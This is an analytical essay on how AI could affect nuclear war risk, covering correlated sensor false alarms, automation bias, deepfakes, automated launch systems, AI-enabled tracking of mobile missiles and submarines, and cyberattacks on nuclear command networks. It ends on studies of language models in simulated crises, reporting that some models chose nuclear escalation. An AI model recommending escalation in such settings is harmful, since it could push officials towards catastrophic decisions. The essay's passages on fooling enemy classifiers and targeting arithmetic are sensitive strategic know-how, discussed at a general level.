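Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in some short period is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. In 10 million such periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 990 of roughly 11,000 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack after a single alarm is about 9%, even though the sensor is very accurate.

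A second, equally accurate sensor with unrelated faults would also go off in about 980 of the 990 real attacks but in only 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If both sensors went off, an attack would therefore be about 99% likely.

Now suppose that both sensors send their data through the same AI model. If the model mistakes something harmless for a missile in the first sensor's data, it makes the same mistake with the second sensor's data half the time. The second alarm now confirms about 5,000 of the false alarms as well as the 980 real attacks, so when both alarms sound, an attack is only about 16% likely. The second warning adds much less evidence than it seems to, as is also the case when agencies rely on one model.

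The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| What the officer knows | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% |
| Two independent alarms | 99% |
| Two alarms that share a model | 16% |
| One alarm, and nothing on an independent second sensor | 0.1% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when an attack already seemed 1% likely | 91% |

The figures are invented, but real false alarms have followed the same pattern. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes. The command centres' screens agreed only because they all showed the same false data.

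On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then several more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had produced the signals. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than a handful of missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate immediately. His superiors could also have waited for the radars, so it is hard to know how close the world came to war.

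The reports of additional missiles that Petrov received added little evidence, because they all came from the same satellites. In both incidents, the useful evidence came from a separate source that showed no attack. If one AI system combined all the sensor data before anyone looked at it, officers might lose the chance to compare the sources.

The last row of the table shows why the timing of an alarm matters. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when US-Soviet relations were very bad. An officer who already thought war was likely could reasonably have found the same warning much more convincing.

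### The case for better warning

AI could prevent some false alarms. If it cut each sensor's false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, people would have a tenth as many false alarms to misjudge. The probability of an attack after a single alarm would then be about 50% instead of 9%.

AI could also help operators find broken equipment. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false warnings at NORAD, and software that looked for unusual readings might have caught the problem sooner. Schwartz and Horowitz add that better warning systems would miss fewer real attacks. A government that trusted its sensors would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and so less reason to launch early in a crisis.

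AI can make simultaneous false alarms more common, even if it makes each sensor more accurate, by making the sensors less independent. If two independent sensors each give a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods without an attack, both will do so in about one in a million. If AI made each sensor ten times more accurate but caused the second to repeat half of the first one's false alarms, both would give a false alarm in about one in 20,000 periods, or 50 times as often. A government could avoid this by using AI to analyse one set of sensors and separate, simpler software to analyse another.

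It is also uncertain whether AI would have prevented the two famous false alarms. A classifier could have learned to recognise sunlight on clouds, but only if the Soviet engineers had thought to include examples in its training data. In 1979 the false data came from an exercise simulating a Soviet attack, so a model trained to recognise attacks might well have classified it as real. Software that compared the screens with the original sensor data would have been more useful.

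### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Engineers can train a model to detect missiles because countries regularly launch rockets and test missiles. But they have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train on simulations, and a real attacker might, perhaps deliberately, do something the simulations left out. AI Frontiers notes that researchers have found it very difficult to make AI reliable against opponents who manipulate its inputs.

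This also means that nobody can properly measure the 99% detection rate in the example, only estimate it from tests. Years of peace would reveal the sensor's false-alarm rate under ordinary conditions, but that rate might change in a crisis, when opponents move their forces, jam signals and hold exercises.

Judging intentions is harder still, because there are few past crises to learn from. The Soviet Union tried with a computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during NATO's Able Archer exercise. A language model would be far more capable than VRYAN, but it could make a similar mistake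 if analysts gave it mainly reports that supported their fears.

### Will people overrule the machine?

Petrov doubted his computer, but an officer with a much better one might not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested future American officers for this bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the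 same task in an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets changed to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the bias because they also count trials in which the AI was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. Both groups failed to act on correct AI advice much more often, in about 45% of trials, though many participants may have trusted their first answer.

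The results suggest that military training helps, but they are weak evidence about whether it would help in a missile warning centre. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the civilians had done the task three years earlier. The cadets could also look at the aircraft, whereas a warning officer sees only what the sensors and software provide.

Less encouragingly, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Trusting a well-tested system more is normally sensible, but any AI in a warning centre would have passed many tests, and might have worked perfectly for years before its first serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of over-reliance when the automation was consistently accurate than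 when its accuracy varied.

Too little trust in automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In a nuclear crisis, officers could likewise ignore an AI system that correctly classified an alarm as false.

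### Less time to think

AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic weapons reduce this to under 10 minutes. These weapons separate from a rocket and glide towards the target, using AI-enabled navigation and control to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. The second estimate seems too pessimistic for a country with good warning satellites, which would still detect the rocket at launch. A country that depended on ground radar would lose much more time.

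Leaders under time pressure also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first few days and later had time to reject them. A president with eight minutes to decide wouldn't have time to reconsider.

Faster analysis could give some of this time back. If software cut the time needed to check an alarm from six minutes to two, the president would have four more minutes to think. But the benefit would disappear if commanders came to expect faster decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that AI could shorten the decision process so much that people would have to rely on AI to keep up.

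Conventional war shows why armed forces want this speed. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, the American targeting software Maven Smart System gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Speed also leaves less time for checking. Agahi cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed more than 150 people. It is hard to tell from public information how much AI contributed to that mistake.

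Nuclear targeting is less urgent. AI Frontiers points out that most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance, so nobody needs AI to find a new one every few minutes. The time pressure comes mainly from the fear that an attack will destroy the weapons or kill the leaders before those leaders can respond.

### Fabricated images and statements

Leaders also learn about a crisis from television, social media and messages from colleagues, and some of what they see may be fake. In December 2016, a hoax that did not need AI deceived Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif. A website falsely reported that a former Israeli defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Asif did not check the story before responding on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too.

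AI makes such fakes easier to make and more convincing. During the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fabricated video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter aircraft, and Indian news outlets repeated the claim. A few days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in parliament by quoting the front page of a British newspaper. The Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* showed that the page was fake. According to AI Frontiers, both American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and helped spread them.

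None of these fakes is known to have changed a military decision, and the false front page was flattering rather than threatening. A fabricated video of an opponent ordering its missile crews to prepare would be more dangerous, even if it convinced no one that an attack had begun. If it raised a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single false alarm from a sensor would then make an attack seem 91% likely.

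Governments have better ways to check a video than the public does, including spies, diplomats and direct lines to the other side. These checks would probably expose most fakes within hours. The risk is greatest if a fake appears shortly before an alarm, when officials may have only minutes to check either.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", that automated part of the launch process itself. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once leaders had switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was down, Perimeter gave the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

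A person therefore still had to launch the weapons. Perimeter also reacted to explosions, not to warnings of an attack. This may have made a false alarm less dangerous, because leaders who expected Perimeter to guarantee retaliation could wait to see whether any warheads landed.

But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, caused by an accident or a terrorist group, could have met both conditions at once by setting off the sensors and cutting the link to the leadership. The officer in the bunker would then have had to work out what had happened from very little information.

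Some Americans think the United States may need something similar. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could destroy the command system before a president had time to respond. They proposed an automated response system based on AI so the United States could still retaliate.

### Would an automated threat work?

Automation might also appeal to a government that wants to intimidate its opponents. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver then knows that he must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether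 handing the launch decision to a machine would have a similar effect.

Participants in the three experiments read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, President Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Either Putin kept control of the launch, or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had given the order. Members of the public read one of these two nuclear threats, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

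| | British public, 2023 | British public, 2024 | British MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, support fell by 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

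In the 2023 experiment, the automated version stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later experiments because a real system might let Putin override the computer.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy. On average, they put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 34% after the vague threat and about 39% after either explicit one. Puzzlingly, automation made them less willing to defy the threat without making it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, or may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

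The experiments probably exaggerate the advantage of automation. In a real crisis, NATO could not be sure that the system was switched on, and Putin might claim to have automated his forces while keeping control of them. In the 2023 experiment, explicit nuclear threats also made the public see Russia as more threatening and increased support for higher defence spending. A government considering automation would have to weigh a small and uncertain gain against these drawbacks and the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

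### Why leaders may refuse to delegate, and why that isn't enough

AI Frontiers argues that no leader will let AI decide whether to launch. Politicians have great confidence in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a nuclear launch, and he has shown no wish to share power. An American president who proposed to automate the decision would face a public outcry. Leaders also have little to gain from automation, since the present system already lets them launch quickly, and the technology would have to be extremely reliable.

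This is convincing for leaders who expect to stay alive and in control. Perimeter is a partial exception because it was designed for use when the leaders were probably dead. Authoritarian leaders who guarded their power closely accepted it, presumably because it took no power from them while they lived. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, although they accept that AI could make more rational decisions than people. A small nuclear state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might see a fully automated system as its best protection. Several nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control, but such pledges may not stop a government in that position.

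The essay also says that leaders would not blindly follow AI's advice against their own judgement. This is probably true, but the main danger of decision support is that AI could shape that judgement without giving any advice. Suppose officers tell a president that two separate systems have detected an attack, and he concludes that it is almost certainly real. If both systems use the same model, the true chance of an attack might be only 16%. He could refuse all advice from AI, make the decision himself and still start a nuclear war by mistake, because nothing he had heard would give him a reason to doubt his conclusion.

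AI Frontiers accepts much of this. It warns that military AI can produce false information and that leaders may misunderstand what the technology can do, and it regards human miscalculation as a more realistic danger than a machine launching weapons by itself. The disagreement is mainly about whether these problems could affect nuclear decisions. They could, through intelligence reports and combined sensor data, even if AI never had authority to launch. To guard against this, officers would need to know which warnings depend on the same software, and to have direct access to the original sensor data, as they had in 1979.

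## AI, cyberattack and the survival of nuclear forces

A leader who believed that an enemy's first strike could destroy all his missiles would have a reason to launch early, even if his warning systems never gave a false alarm. States guard against such a strike by putting missiles on lorries and submarines, which an enemy must find before it can destroy them. AI could weaken this protection by making the missiles easier to find, or by helping hackers break into the networks that control them.

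Efforts to find hidden missiles long predate today's AI. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States tracked submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War more successfully than most analysts believe. In the late 1980s, an American project tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles.

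In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) asked whether newer AI could find an enemy's nuclear missile launchers by 2040. The RAND study drew on three workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers, who disagreed. "Complacents" thought poor data and good decoys would always prevent it. "Alarmists" thought AI would expose the launchers, or would frighten rivals even if it barely worked. "Subversionists" expected opponents to trick any such system. Geist and Lohn concluded that finding all of an enemy's launchers was extremely hard, but that a tracking system could be destabilising if rivals merely believed it worked.

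### From a satellite image to a destroyed launcher

A mobile launcher will survive unless an attacker observes the right area, picks out the launcher from other vehicles, follows it, and hits it before it moves away.

Observation has improved most. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites that together photograph a target about six times a day and can show details half a metre across (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). But their cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, conditions that occur over land only about 30% of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found all four were visible at once less than 1% of the time.

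Radar works at night and through cloud. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites could image a given area only 20–40% of the time and would cost $33–46 billion to design and build. Each extra satellite would have cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but they cover ground about 100 times more slowly than the large ones. Matching one large satellite would therefore take 100 of them and cost $0.5–1 billion, so the price of radar coverage has fallen much less than the price of a single satellite. Fetter and Sankaran still think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. Other satellites can locate a launcher by its radio transmissions.

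Analysts could not examine so much data by hand, so they would need AI to identify the launchers. Suppose 100 launchers are hidden among 100,000 ordinary lorries, and a classifier recognises 99% of launchers but mistakes 1% of lorries for launchers. It would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries. To reduce the false targets to 10, it would have to mislabel no more than one lorry in 10,000.

A model can be much less accurate than its own estimate suggests. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. If the same figures applied to an attack on 100 launchers, a commander who relied on that estimate would expect 10 to escape, but 75 would. The test is several years old and newer models are better,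 but nobody could check their accuracy against a rival's wartime behaviour before the war.

The attacker must also keep track of the launchers. Suppose software has a 1% chance of losing each launcher in any ten minutes and takes an hour to find it again. On average, it would follow a launcher for about 1,000 minutes before losing it for 60. At any moment about six of 100 launchers would be missing, and the chance of having all 100 in view would be about 0.3%.

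Even with perfect tracking, an attacker would still have to hit a moving target. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h during a missile's 30-minute flight could end up anywhere within 20 km of where it started. If a nuclear warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, the attacker needs seven warheads to cover 20 km of a single road in each direction, and at least 44 to cover the whole circle the launcher could reach. Fetter and Sankaran give similar ranges, from several to a dozen warheads for one road and at least several dozen if the launcher can use other roads or leave them. Attacking 100 launchers would take 700 warheads at seven each, which is about two-fifths of those the United States has deployed, or at least 4,400 if each launcher's whole circle had to be covered, which is more than the entire US stockpile.

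Shorter flight times help the attacker a great deal. Geist and Lohn calculated that an attacker firing from a submarine ten minutes away would need three large warheads or five smaller ones for each launcher. It would need only one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by, and with a flight time of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work. But the attacker would have to move these weapons close to its rival's territory, and the rival would probably notice.

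The attacker could also send new directions to a missile in flight. The United States has avoided building nuclear missiles that can receive such directions because an enemy might interfere with the signal and perhaps even divert the warhead.

### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attack destroys each one independently with probability p. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. If p is 0.95, five survive on average and the chance that none does is about 0.6%. If p is 0.99, one survives on average and the chance that none does is about 37%. An attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of destroying all 100 would need p to be about 0.9995.

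In practice the launchers' fates would not be independent. A new kind of camouflage might fool the attacker's classifier everywhere at once. A shared failure on the defender's side, such as hackers breaking into the network that records where every launcher is, could be just as important. The table gives each of these two events a 10% chance.

| Assumption | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
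|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Independent, p = 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| p = 0.95, but a 10% chance that hackers expose every launcher and all are destroyed | 4.5 | 11% |
| p = 0.99, but a 10% chance that camouflage defeats the attack completely | 10.9 | 33% |

In the third row, the average hardly changes, but the attacker's chance of complete success rises from 0.6% to 11%. In the last row, the attacker faces a 10% chance that all 100 launchers survive. An average is a poor measure of either danger, so a government needs to know what its launchers have in common as well as how hard each is to find.

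Missile defence could intercept some of the weapons that survive an attack. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that an attacker with a working defence might not have to destroy every weapon. But if that defence had an independent 90% chance of stopping each of 30 surviving warheads, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4%. Russia and China are also developing hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly too low for the interceptors meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles.

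*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk. The arithmetic supports the point about uncertainty. The claim that the country could probably carry out such a strike is much harder to assess, because it depends on technology that does not exist.

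### What recent attacks show

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's missile force. It claimed to have destroyed 120 mobile launchers, about a third of the total, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. The same month, Ukraine used small drones hidden in lorries to hit about 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents these attacks as evidence that strategic forces are becoming harder to protect.

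Both operations are weak evidence about AI. They relied on agents and smuggled drones, and took many months to prepare. If Israel's figure is right, two-thirds of the Iranian launchers survived, and a strike that left that share of a nuclear force intact would be a catastrophic failure. Israel could also attack repeatedly, while a disarming nuclear strike has to succeed almost at once.

The article's analysis of China is more worrying. Using a model that the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang published in 2020, it estimates that none of China's current silos would survive an American nuclear attack. In the 2030s, such an attack could leave a larger Chinese mobile force with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, even if the launchers were on high alert. In peacetime, when most launchers are in their garrisons, far fewer would survive.

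Thirty warheads could still devastate American cities. The United States would also have to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia, and some of its conventional missiles could not reach targets deep inside China. CSIS therefore warns against trying to exploit this advantage, but China cannot count on American leaders to agree.

### Why submarines are harder to find

Light and most radio waves travel only a short distance through seawater, so navies mainly listen for submarines with sonar. AI could help separate a submarine's faint machinery noise from the sound of ships, waves and animals, and combine readings from many sensors.

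Researchers are also using AI to improve magnetic detectors, which sense the small disturbance a metal hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, add that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive detectors easier to use at sea. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

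Physics limits the range of magnetic detection. Far from a submarine, its magnetic signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector needs eight times the sensitivity to double its range. Covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres at once would take about 3.2 million detectors with a range of 1 km. About 32,000 would be enough if each had a range of 10 km, but they would have to be 1,000 times as sensitive. AI can remove some of the background noise, but it cannot recover a signal that never reached the detector.

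Radar satellites would also struggle to find submarines. A shallow, fast-moving submarine raises surface waves of 10–20 cm, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. When it scans a large area, its images are about ten times coarser. Fetter and Sankaran say that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres would produce no detectable waves.

Pruet and colleagues, who wrote their paper for OpenAI, imagine AI speeding up undersea-sensing research tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. The scenario is a useful warning about weapons that take decades to build, but it is not a forecast. They say there is no sound way to project how far AI will speed up science, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in people believing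 that it will. Faster research might produce better detectors, but it would not change how magnetic fields weaken with distance.

An attacker could wait outside a port or in a narrow strait and follow a submarine from there, instead of searching the whole ocean. The danger is greater for states with few submarines. The United Kingdom, for example, may have only one missile submarine on patrol, so an enemy that found it might not need to find another. China's missile submarines are much noisier than American or Russian ones. CSIS expects that they would have to stay in protected waters near China in a crisis, and their missiles could not reach most of the United States from there. AI would make this existing problem worse.

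### Fear of a disarming strike

The same uncertainty can deter an attacker and frighten a defender. At p = 0.95, a cautious attacker will focus on the 99.4% chance that at least one launcher survives, while a cautious defender will worry that only five are likely to survive and that some of those may break down or never receive the order to fire. Each is reasonably planning for its own worst case.

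This is why Geist and Lohn think a tracking system that nearly works might be even more dangerous than one that works. The defender cannot inspect the attacker's software, and has to guess what it can do from satellite launches, budgets and rumours. Countries may also feel threatened by a system aimed at someone else. In 2018 Reuters reported a secret Pentagon programme that used AI to look for signs that North Korea was preparing to launch missiles. Russia and China could reasonably worry that the same software would one day be able to find their launchers too.

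Governments may respond to this fear in ways that make a crisis more dangerous. A state might move its launchers out of their garrisons early, and its rival could mistake this for preparation to attack. The rival might also see the launchers getting ready to leave and decide to strike before they dispersed.

Geist and Lohn suggest that Russia's fears for its mobile missiles contributed to its decision to build the Sarmat, a large silo-based missile. An attack could destroy the silos, which gives Russia a stronger reason to launch on warning and makes a false alarm more dangerous. They also cite Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, then called Status-6, which would use AI to find its way around American defences. Russia had other reasons for both weapons, including American missile defence, so it is hard to know how much AI had to do with them.

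*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states' beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk they will accept when adding AI to their nuclear forces. A government that expected its rival's tracking system to work within a few years might deploy new technology of its own before testing it properly. Participants in the RAND workshops thought the most dangerous time would be just after AI made a new capability possible, when both sides were most likely to misjudge it.

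### Why spying can look like an attack

An intruder who wants to spy on an NC3 network or disable it first has to get past its defences, learn how it works and install software that stays hidden. Software that can copy a message may also be able to delete or alter it, or download new instructions later. A defender who finds such software may not be able to tell whether it was meant for spying or for an attack.

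A defender that discovers an intrusion during a crisis has to consider that orders to its missiles may not get through, even if the intruder was only checking that the defender was not about to attack. The defender could respond by launching sooner, or by letting more officers launch without an order from the capital.

The danger grows when nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how an attack in a conventional war could lead to nuclear escalation that nobody intended. Suppose China disabled an American satellite to stop it guiding conventional forces, but the satellite also carried nuclear orders or watched for missile launches. Acton identifies three ways the United States might react:

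- It might misread the attack as the start of a nuclear one.
- It might fear that further attacks would leave its nuclear forces unable to survive or respond, and act before that happened.
- It might decide to act while it still had the sensors it needed to limit the damage from a nuclear war.

The third reaction could occur even if Washington understood that China had no plans for a nuclear strike, so explaining the purpose of the attack would not be enough to prevent that reaction.

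The same problem arises with missiles. China's DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy DF-26 launchers because they threaten its ships and bases. AI that found them efficiently would help the United States win the conventional battle, but China might see part of its nuclear force disappearing and conclude that a disarming strike had begun.

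The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. This was meant to deter such attacks, but an attacker who misunderstood what a satellite or network was used for could accidentally provoke a nuclear response.

AI could make a cyberattack more likely to hit nuclear communications by mistake. An AI agent might map a military network and choose targets much faster than a human team, without recognising that a server also carried nuclear messages. People make the same error, and good intelligence about the network could prevent it. But a commander who approved hundreds of targets at once would have less time to check what else each target was used for.

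### Stopping missiles before launch

"Left of launch" operations try to stop a missile before it leaves the ground. The name refers to a timeline, where events before the launch appear to its left. An attacker might corrupt guidance software, sabotage parts during manufacture or block the order to fire. These operations are attractive because missiles are very difficult to shoot down in flight.

In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that in 2014 President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Many North Korean tests then failed. Sabotage may have contributed, but so may ordinary engineering problems, and the two are hard to tell apart using public evidence. North Korea still successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017.

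Cyberattacks could greatly change estimates of how many nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, because missiles of the same type often share software. A single hidden flaw might disable all of them, just as compromising one network might reveal the location of every launcher. However, an attacker could not be confident that exploiting the flaw would work, because testing it on the real missiles would reveal it, and the target might already have fixed it by chance in a routine update.

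An attacker cannot use a secret flaw in its rival's missiles to deter that rival, because the rival would fix the flaw once it knew about it. But a rival that merely suspects a flaw may lose confidence in all its missiles and be tempted to use them before the enemy can disable them. Left-of-launch operations are therefore much less dangerous against a few test missiles than against a force on alert.

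*Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) argued that cyber technologies were radically improving the search for launchers, and that the contest between states searching for launchers and states hiding them would last for decades. Ten years later, there is still no public evidence that any state can track all of a major power's mobile missiles, though a state that could would keep it secret.

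### What tests of AI hacking can show

AI systems are rapidly getting better at hacking. Pruet and colleagues cite this as an example of "spiky AI", by which they mean systems with extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas. A state could therefore gain a powerful hacking tool before AI had changed much else about its armed forces.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the hacking abilities of advanced models. Testers often use a simulated network, called a test range, and normally give the model a set target to attack. These tests are useful for comparing newer models with older ones.

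An NC3 network is a very different target from a test range. Much of it has no connection to the internet, and it may use old or specially made equipment that was not in any public model's training data. The attacker would have to get in through a supplier, an insider or some other indirect route, as the Stuxnet computer worm did when it reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant. The attack would then have to stay hidden from defenders, perhaps for years, and work at the right moment. Success in a simulation is weak evidence that an attacker could do all this.

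But an intruder could cause a crisis without controlling the missiles. It might be enough to disrupt a warning system, or to plant hidden code that the defender finds and fears is part of an attack. Either would be much easier than taking control of missiles, and AI could put both within reach of more states and criminal groups.

AI also helps defenders, who can use it to search their own code for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Defenders have the advantage of seeing the whole system, but they can't change NC3 software quickly, because a faulty repair might itself block a valid order. If AI finds a hundred flaws in a week and engineers need months to test each repair, the network could remain vulnerable long after its owners learn of the flaws.

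### Can hiding keep up with finding?

States can hide a launcher in many ways, such as camouflaging it, jamming radars, sending messages by buried cable instead of radio, and moving it when no satellite is overhead. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked from the outside like an ordinary lorry. Even in the sharpest satellite image, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads.

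AI makes some of these tricks more effective. It could generate realistic false radio traffic, which would let a state cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. A state can also use AI to find patterns that fool an enemy's classifier. Small changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a classifier give the wrong answer. A pattern that fools one model often fools others, so a state can develop it on its own model without seeing the enemy's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed methods of protecting classifiers against such changes.

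This favours the side that is hiding but does not guarantee its success. Fetter and Sankaran report that neither side in this research has found a method that always works. The defender can't test its camouflage against the enemy's secret software, and a trick that fools a camera may not fool radar. If the attacker combines several sensors, the defender has to deceive them all.

Even so, the attacker has the harder task, because nearly every part of its system must work the first time, while the defender needs only a few weapons to survive. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and unintentionally confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers made 11 changes to the software before it worked properly, but an attacker would have no time to make any during a disarming nuclear strike.

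New technology can also make nuclear forces more resilient. If 30,000 small communication satellites were in orbit, about two dozen would be high above any point on Earth, and an enemy could not easily destroy enough of them to stop orders getting through. But armed forces would probably use the same satellites for conventional war, which would make nuclear and conventional communications more entangled and give an enemy a reason to attack the satellites.

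These countermeasures are most convincing for Russia and the United States, which have large forces and many quiet submarines. North Korea has a small arsenal and territory, and much less ability to test its camouflage against modern AI. China is in between and can improve its position by dispersing its launchers more often and building quieter submarines.

*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) takes the threat to mobile missiles and submarines more seriously, and suggests that nuclear states could manage it by strengthening deterrence, building defences or negotiating. Geist and Lohn propose an agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike at least a certain distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors could check the locations of missiles and aircraft much more easily than what a rival's AI was able to find. Acton and his colleagues have proposed barring other countries' spacecraft from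 zones around important satellites. Either agreement would give a frightened government more time before it had to assume that an attack was coming, though neither would stop AI from improving.

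## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

In a nuclear crisis, an official could ask a language model what an opponent intends or how to respond. To study what a model might answer, researchers have put language models in simulated crises. The models almost never choose to use a nuclear weapon in some of these tests, and nearly always do in others. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has produced both results, so the results depend heavily on how the test is designed.

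### The first simulations

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 days, with a single model playing all eight in each simulation. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every day each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

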